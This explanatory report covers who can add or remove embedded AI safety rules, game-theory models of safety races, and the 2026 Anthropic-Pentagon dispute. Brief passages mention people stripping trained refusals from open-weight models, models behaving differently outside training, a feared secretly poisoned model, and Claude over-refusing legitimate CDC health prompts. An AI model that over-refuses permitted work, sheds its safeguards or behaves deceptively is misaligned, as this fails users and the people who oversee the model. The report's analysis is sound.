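# Why no single actor can decide whether AI systems are built with embedded safety rules

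## What an embedded safety rule is and who can add or remove it

An embedded safety rule is a limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do that someone builds into the system. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or an image generator may have a filter that discards certain pictures before the user receives them. Some companies train AI models and others build products on them, governments regulate and buy them, and private people download and alter some of them. Each of these parties controls only part of what a system contains.

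A universal rule is an embedded safety rule that every AI system of a given kind has, whoever built it and wherever it runs. A well-known fictional example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (do not harm people, obey them, preserve yourself, in that order), which a single manufacturer builds into the brain of every robot it sells. AI has no single manufacturer, since several companies in several countries train frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time), and far more people can modify models that others have trained.

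### Where a rule can sit

Most of the rules that people notice are stored in a model's weights, the numbers that a developer (the company or group that trains the model) adjusts during training. The developer gives the model examples of requests and good answers, and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to give answers like these. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its written rulebook to create synthetic training data, which is text made for training rather than collected from people. Anyone who copies the weights copies the trained rules along with everything else the model learned.

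A rule can also be part of the software around the model. A filter blocks text or images that match some pattern. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores each request or answer and stops the ones that look dangerous. A standing instruction is text that the service operator puts before every conversation. All three are quicker to change than the weights, and they stay on the server, so someone who obtains only the weights gets none of them.

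The last place to embed a rule is the hardware. A chip could stop working unless its maker renewed a licence, or be limited to connecting with no more than a set number of other chips. Such a limit would bind any model that ran on the chip, including one whose developer wanted no rules. It would also be crude, because a chip carries out arithmetic, and nothing in that arithmetic distinguishes writing a poem from writing malware. Export controls restrict who can get a chip but embed no rule in it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, according to *International Governance*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA.

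### Rules in the contract

A usage policy forbids certain uses by contract, whether or not the system itself blocks them. Anthropic's latest policy, in effect from 12 November 2026, prohibits arming drones and tracking people without their consent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic also uses the policy to require safeguards that it can't train into a model or install itself, because they have to be in place on the customer's premises. A customer who connects Claude to dangerous physical equipment must be able to monitor and stop that equipment, and the equipment must stay safe if Claude disconnects.

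Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* summarises a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which a French advertising firm, LKM Company, had Claude write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages to fill some 70 fake news sites. Claude's training did not prevent this, and it is hard to see how it could have, since a request to rewrite one article looks much the same whether it comes from a newsroom or a fake news operation.

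Sometimes a company writes the same rule into both its contract with users and its model. Anthropic's new policy forbids prolonged, pointless cruelty toward its models, and the company enforces this mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The user keeps the account and can start a new chat immediately, so the built-in rule is much weaker than the contractual one.

### Two published rulebooks

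Some developers publish documents describing the behaviour they train their models toward. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

Most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* concerns character and judgment, but it also contains seven "hard constraints" that neither users nor businesses building on Claude can unlock. One is that Claude should never create "cyberweapons or malicious code that could cause significant damage if deployed". Others cover weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and water systems, and help with an illegitimate seizure of absolute power. The document also sets defaults, which the people using Claude can change. A service for medical providers may switch off the guidelines on how to talk about suicide, and an ordinary user may switch off the disclaimer on a persuasive essay.

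OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules come only from the Spec and the detailed policies under it, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come "system" rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context can override. OpenAI also commits to a few red-line principles, the first of which begins, "Our models should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". OpenAI has revised the Spec since, most recently on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same.

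OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should support the rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own initiative. OpenAI wants the model to follow the order of authority even where some people would dislike the result, because a model that chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of the social good would make OpenAI a judge of morality at large. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and treats the hard constraints as a backstop in case that fails. It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

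CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the latest revision of the Spec, which OpenAI reorganised around five values, as an echo of Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two companies' approaches has, if anything, widened. His reading seems better, because the revision did not change the order of authority.

The disagreement matters less, though, for the question of who can remove a rule. Under one of its hard constraints, Claude must not substantially undermine Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct its models. If Claude refused an instruction from Anthropic, the refusal would therefore last only until Anthropic chose to retrain the model.

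### A trained rule is a tendency

Training makes some answers more likely than others, so a rule in the weights is a learned tendency to answer in a certain way. Neither rulebook is a program, and no code inside the model checks each request against the list of hard constraints. A model that refuses 99.9 percent of some kind of dangerous request fails to refuse about a thousand out of every million.

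Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledged with its October revision that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. OpenAI gives four reasons for the mismatch. Training may lag behind a change in the text. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. No training process covers every situation that arises when very large numbers of people use a model. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

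Even perfect obedience to the hard constraints would leave a further gap. Anthropic means them for flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it is crossing the line. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces may never trigger them, and Anthropic accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a catastrophe without breaking any. This is a large part of the case for adding rules in software on top of trained ones. Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude need not be the last line of defence, because Anthropic and its customers can have their own safeguards.

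### From the chip to the download

Most of the relevant parties are involved in the life of a single model. The first is a chip designer, which could build a limit into the hardware but has no part in what the model learns. A data centre then houses the chips and rents them out. Its owner can turn a customer away and can measure compute, the amount of calculation a customer uses. One proposal that CeSIA describes would therefore have cloud providers report very large users to regulators. But the amount of compute used does not reveal what rules, if any, the resulting model carries.

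The developer has the most power over the rule because it chooses the training data, writes the instructions, runs the classifiers and can undo any of it later. A government doesn't control the system directly, so it has to act through those who do, by passing a law or setting terms as a customer. It may want to add a rule or, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, remove one. CeSIA argues against relying on national regulation alone because no country has a monopoly on development, so a strict law in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to build what they like.

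The deployer is a company, agency or person that offers or uses a model that someone else trained. (OpenAI's documents call such customers "developers", and Anthropic's call them "operators".) A deployer that reaches the model through the developer's servers can add restrictions freely and can change the defaults, but it cannot change the hard rules. OpenAI gives deployers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. By the same reasoning, a deployer that adds a safety rule its competitors lack may lose customers.

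The final party is anyone who downloads the model, which is possible only if the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model. They have the whole model on their own machine, so they can leave off the filters, write new instructions and retrain the weights. People regularly use this freedom to remove trained refusals.

| Actor | Can it add a rule? | Can it remove a rule? | Can it check a rule? |
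|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | In hardware only, and crudely | Only its own hardware limits | No |
| Data centre | Only if it also runs the model as a service; otherwise it can just refuse the customer | Only a rule it added itself | It can measure compute, which does not reveal the rules |
| Developer | Yes, in weights and software | Yes, by retraining or editing | Yes, more fully than anyone else |
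| Government | Through others, by law or contract | Through others, by law or contract | Where a law or contract gives it access |
| Deployer using the developer's servers | Yes, with instructions and filters | Defaults and its own additions | By testing the answers |
| Person who downloads the weights | Yes, in weights and software | Yes | Yes, on their own copy, which others cannot see |

### Writing, installing and keeping

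Putting a rule into AI involves at least three decisions, and different people can make them.

Anyone can write a safety rule, including legislators. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Anthropic names its constitution's main authors, but Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't say who must approve changes. Writing a rule is the easy part, since both companies have released their texts for anyone to use without permission, and a rival could adopt either one in full.

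Someone then has to install the rule, which means getting a system to follow it. Only people with access to the weights, the surrounding software or the hardware can do that. Even a single company may install a rule in only some of its systems. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models and has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. OpenAI applies certain commitments, such as keeping customisation from overriding its firmer principles, to its own consumer products. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same commitments but does not require them to.

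Keeping a rule in place is a separate, ongoing decision. A developer whose model runs only on its own servers makes that decision with every update. In the October revision, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he relays an assessment by one of Anthropic's models that users could already override the principle before. Whatever the practical effect, OpenAI needed nobody's consent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them decides whether to keep the rule, and later revisions of the rulebook don't affect those copies.

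### What a universal rule would need

This report tests the claim that a safety rule can be universal only if everyone who can build or alter a model agrees to it, or if some authority has power over all of them. A system has a rule only if the people who control its rules install it and keep it there. If one of them is unwilling and nobody can compel that person, at least one system will lack the rule.

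How hard it is to get agreement depends heavily on the kind of system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested that any computing cluster above an extremely high threshold should submit to something like international weapons inspectors. CeSIA quotes him guessing that there might be five such clusters in the world. The owners of five clusters could conceivably agree, but a rule that covers every chatbot would need the agreement of everyone who has a downloaded model and a computer good enough to retrain it.

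The Brussels effect is probably at most a partial way around both conditions. Companies that want to sell in the European Union often find it cheaper to meet EU standards everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. An American company may therefore follow EU standards in Brazil, even though the EU has no authority over its sales there and it has signed no agreement about Brazil. CeSIA expects the effect could be significant for frontier AI. But it depends on a second version being expensive, which is doubtful for rules in software because a company can run a filter in one country and turn it off in another. The effect also does not affect developers with no interest in European customers. CeSIA attributes governments' reluctance to regulate alone to a fear that whoever accepts strict rules first will fall behind those who do not, and the Brussels effect does not remove that fear.

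## Why rival developers may leave out rules they would all prefer

Companies that fear falling behind can all leave a safety rule out of their systems, even though each would prefer that everyone included it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens and what would have to change to prevent it.

### Two developers and one costly rule

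Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to install a safety rule. Installing it has a drawback, perhaps months of testing or the loss of customers who want the forbidden service. If both install it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip it, each gets only 1, because accidents damage the whole industry. If only one skips it, that developer finishes sooner and takes customers from its rival, so it gets 4 and the rival gets 0.

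| Payoff to one developer | Rival installs | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Skips the rule | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by skipping the rules, whatever its rival does. If the rival installs them, skipping gets a developer 4 instead of 3, and if the rival skips them, 1 instead of 0. Both developers therefore skip and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had installed the rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to install doesn't help by itself, because each developer does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps theirs.

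An authority can make installing the rules each developer's best choice by fining those that skip them. Skipping never gains a developer more than 1, so an expected fine above 1 is enough. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a fine of 5 works only if that chance is above 20 percent. If the authority catches one in ten developers that skip the rules, the fine has to be above 10.

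The fine also has to apply to both developers. If only one is subject to the authority, that one installs the rule and the other skips it. The regulated developer then gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no law. Fear of this outcome makes governments reluctant to regulate alone.

The fine needed to deter skipping also grows with the size of the prize. If a lone skipper's payoff were 100 instead of 4, the expected fine would have to exceed 97, and with a 20 percent chance of detection the fine itself would have to exceed 485. But a company can't pay more than it has. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) similarly argues that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe if the damages it owes for accidents are limited to what it can pay.

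### When trust is enough

The incentives change if a lone skipper gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid products they think are unsafe, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer whose rival installs the rule now does better to install it too (3 against 2), while one whose rival skips it still does better to skip it (1 against 0). Both "all install" and "none install" are therefore stable, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

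Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let p be the probability that the other developer cooperates. Cooperating pays when

p × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (payoff if only I cooperate)

is greater than

p × (payoff if only I defect) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both defect).

With the changed payoffs this becomes 3p > 2p + (1 − p), so a developer should install the rule if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. With the original payoffs it becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is false however much the developer trusts its rival.

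So trust can substitute for a fine only where a developer wouldn't benefit from cheating on a cooperative rival. Askell and colleagues therefore list trust alongside four factors that concern the payoffs: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a larger loss when everyone defects. Liability, regulation and customers who care about safety all affect these payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety.

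Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile even with the same payoffs. Suppose each developer installs the rule until it sees the other skip it, then skips it in every later round. A developer that skips first gets 4 once and 1 in each later round, while a developer that keeps installing gets 3 each time. Installing is at least as good as skipping if, after every round, there is at least a one in three chance of another. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because if both developers always skip the rule, neither gains by installing it alone. It also requires each developer to be able to see when the other has skipped the rule.

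Askell and colleagues offer some evidence from other industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties.

### Twenty developers instead of two

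A universal rule becomes much harder to achieve as the number of developers grows, even when nearly all of them are willing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the problem with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least willing member determines the result for everyone.

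If 20 developers each have a 95 percent chance of installing a rule, independently of one another, the chance that all of them install it is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. For that chance to be 95 percent, each developer would have to be about 99.7 percent likely to install the rule.

The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, but they copy each other's methods, answer to some of the same governments and worry about the same scandals. If all 20 decided as a block, the chance that all would install the rule would be 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that every developer is equally likely to install the rule. If 19 were certain to install it and one was certain to refuse, the average would still be 95 percent, but the chance of a universal rule would be zero. For real developers the second problem seems more serious, because a developer that objects to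 a rule on principle won't install it by chance. Identifying that developer would be more useful than raising the average.

The effect of a single gap depends on the rule. On average, 19 of the 20 developers in the example install it. That removes most of the harm if the rule stops chatbots from insulting their users, but if it stops them from explaining how to make a nerve agent, a determined person can still use the one chatbot without the rule.

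### The most optimistic judge decides

The developers described so far all agree that the rule is good and skip it only for gain, but a developer may also leave out a rule because it thinks the rule does more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. The action could be releasing a model without a rule that restricts its answers about viruses, because the benefit to medical researchers seems to outweigh the danger. Each person estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is above zero.

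Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has a random, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person goes ahead only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five people, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. With 20 people, it is 97 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if the average estimate is very accurate, the highest estimate decides what happens, and it tends to be further above the true value in larger groups.

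If the same five people took a majority vote and kept to the result, they would make the mistake only 3 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend arrangements like this, in which people give up the right to act on their own judgment. They also suggest that each person demand a higher estimate before acting, which requires no communication. In their example, where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, each person in a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only on one above 1.

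Real developers differ from these imaginary judges in two ways. They read the same research, so their errors are probably not independent, which weakens the curse. They also profit from some of the actions they are judging, which strengthens it. If the profit motive raised every estimate by half a point, each developer would go ahead by mistake 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84 percent of the time.

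Bostrom and colleagues raise a good objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked them. They answer that such cases may be easier to remember than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have partly corrected for excessive deference to authority. The objection still applies to AI, because a developer that drops a rule everyone else keeps may be the first to notice that the rule is foolish.

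### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of competition over AI safety, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), rather than simply installing or skipping safety rules. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

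A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But each of the n teams already has a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so every team chooses less safety when there are more teams or more enmity.

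Armstrong and colleagues then work out what happens when teams know more:

| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

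The last row contains Δ because the second team could overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's. If the leader chooses Δ/e, the second team gains nothing by overtaking, because the extra danger cancels out the value of winning. The leader can therefore be careful only when its margin is large.

Putting µ = 2 into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

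| Teams and enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

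The three researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities and usually most dangerous when they know everything. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once and cannot respond when a rival becomes more careful.

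### When regulating a race backfires

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, agree that races can be dangerous, but argue that regulation helps only in some of them. In their model, a careful developer moves at speed 1 and a careless one at a higher speed, s. The careless developer runs a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out all its gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

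If all developers are careless, they finish s times faster than if all are careful, but they lose their gains with probability p. When the final prize is close and large, developers as a group therefore do better if everyone is careful when p is above 1 − 1/s, but careful behaviour spreads through copying only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one.

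If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers are careful without a law. Below 33 percent, a law that slows them all down makes them worse off. Regulation corrects a mistake only between the two. With more developers, the middle band widens and the band where they are careful on their own disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer.

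If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more and the pattern reverses. Developers tend to be careful, and sometimes too careful, in which case closer monitoring would reduce their total gains. In this model, a careless developer that is caught loses one round's income. That loss is serious when income comes mostly from each round's sales but trivial when a huge prize is near, just as a fixed fine stops working as the prize grows.

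Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the competing developers, which leaves out people outside the race. When the prize is near, they find much the same zones even if a setback also hurts rival developers. Leaving out everyone else considerably weakens the case against regulation, because a law that slows developers down may make them worse off and still be worth having if it protects other people.

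### Races in which firms can respond

In two recent models, firms watch each other and react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that improve their technology until they choose to stop for good. Improvement at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm level with its rival compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how likely disaster is. If progress raises profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and disaster arrives at a rate of 20 percent a year, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the rates are reversed, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

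If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If detection is slow, a firm that stops falls behind, and the danger remains because its rival continues unaware. When detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes a stable outcome, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low, they always race to disaster. If it is moderate, both an immediate stop and an endless race are stable, as in the two-developer game with a payoff of 2 for the lone skipper. Faster detection isn't always better at that level of trust, because each firm can be tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

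*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. When the danger is low, firms only race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety research. In between, either can happen. Faster safety research and greater danger both make restraint easier. Restraint is harder when firms hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival notices.

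Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but they were considering knowledge of how strong rivals are, which may show a team that it has to cut corners to win. A firm that learns its rival has slowed down can safely slow down too. Monitoring for AI should therefore concentrate on what developers do about safety, though in practice it may be hard to learn that without also learning how capable their systems are.

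Greater danger doesn't encourage restraint in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting worth little. This result probably differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because of different assumptions about whether one competitor's restraint affects what the other does. If a rival will go ahead regardless, a developer faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice.

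### How well the assumptions fit AI

All these models assume that safety slows developers down or costs them money. That is true of extensive testing and of a rule that forbids a profitable use. It is much less true of refusing to explain nerve agents, since few paying customers want the explanation. The dilemma should therefore be mild for some of the most important rules and severe for rules against things many customers want.

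Most of the models also assume that developers suffer when rules are missing. This is reasonable for a disaster large enough to hit the whole industry, but doubtful for harms that fall on outsiders, such as the people in fake sexual images. If both developers get 3 when both skip the rule, they have no reason to want it, and only a penalty or an angry public would make them adopt it, not more trust between them.

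The idea of a race with a finish line fits AI development less well. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies entering a market later often do better than the first. Developers have less reason to cut corners when coming first is worth less. They also release new models repeatedly, so they can reward and punish each other in ways that a one-off game doesn't allow. But if progress became so fast that one company could gain a decisive lead, the situation would again resemble a one-off game.

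The companies building frontier models are roughly a small, fixed set of players, but the group of people who can download and alter an open-weight model is large and changing. For those models, the weakest-link calculation involves thousands of people instead of 20, and most of them have no ongoing relationship in which to build trust.

Governments can also be rivals. Some people argue that a country, usually the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and avoid rules that would slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this policy has severe problems even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview.

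The hardest thing to know is which payoffs developers face. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. If they meant it, they are in the game where a lone skipper gets 2, and enough confidence in each other would solve the problem. But a developer that would get 4 by cheating has reason to say the same thing, since it also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. His concern with enforcement suggests he expects at least one competitor would cheat to get the 4.

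## Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer that keeps a costly rule while its rivals drop it can expect to lose customers. In early 2026, Anthropic lost the United States military as a customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since issued opposing rulings on that declaration.

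### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute, most of which both sides accept. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then military users could reach Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms for Claude Gov already prohibited the two uses, and nobody at the Pentagon had called these restrictions a security risk.

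In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions first and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

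Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law. A better model could remove the first objection but not the second, because a promise to obey the law would not rule out any surveillance the law fails to prohibit. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who decides than about any planned use.

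Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the two threats fit together badly, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

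Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters, dated 3 March, covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

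### Which rule the Pentagon objected to

The version of Claude that the public uses has rules in its training, in the software around it and in its contract. Claude Gov has a looser set:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains it; the Pentagon and cloud providers test each version before approving it |
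| Software | Safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | A monitor scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general terms | Fewer restrictions: it allows offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

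The two bans that caused the dispute were in the usage policy, and Lin found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Because the bans were not embedded safety rules, a Pentagon official who ignored them would have broken a contract, but the software might not have blocked the use.

Trained refusals had caused trouble elsewhere in the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model trained to be cautious with such questions can't easily distinguish the agency from other users. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode as a reason for distrust, though the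 Pentagon had a different version of Claude with different terms.

The Pentagon's objection began with Anthropic's contract terms. In a memo of 2 March, which Lin called the government's entire rationale, Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic rose when it insisted on terms stricter than the law. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model does not change, and replacing it means training a new one, which the Pentagon can test and reject.

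The government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. Its lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon had this worry regardless of its contractual rights. By that reasoning, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have made Anthropic safe to buy from. The two sides could have settled their original dispute by rewriting a clause, but they were now arguing about who trains the model, and no contract removes that power from a developer.

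### Two laws with different wording

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions under them in different courts. According to Lawfare, a company contesting a designation under the newer law has 60 days to file and goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
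| The risk | That an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | That someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

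Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Lin held that the law covers covert, hostile acts, not a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered, but nothing showed that Hegseth had considered any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

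Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving it a chance to respond first. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she wrote that it is free to choose any AI supplier it likes.

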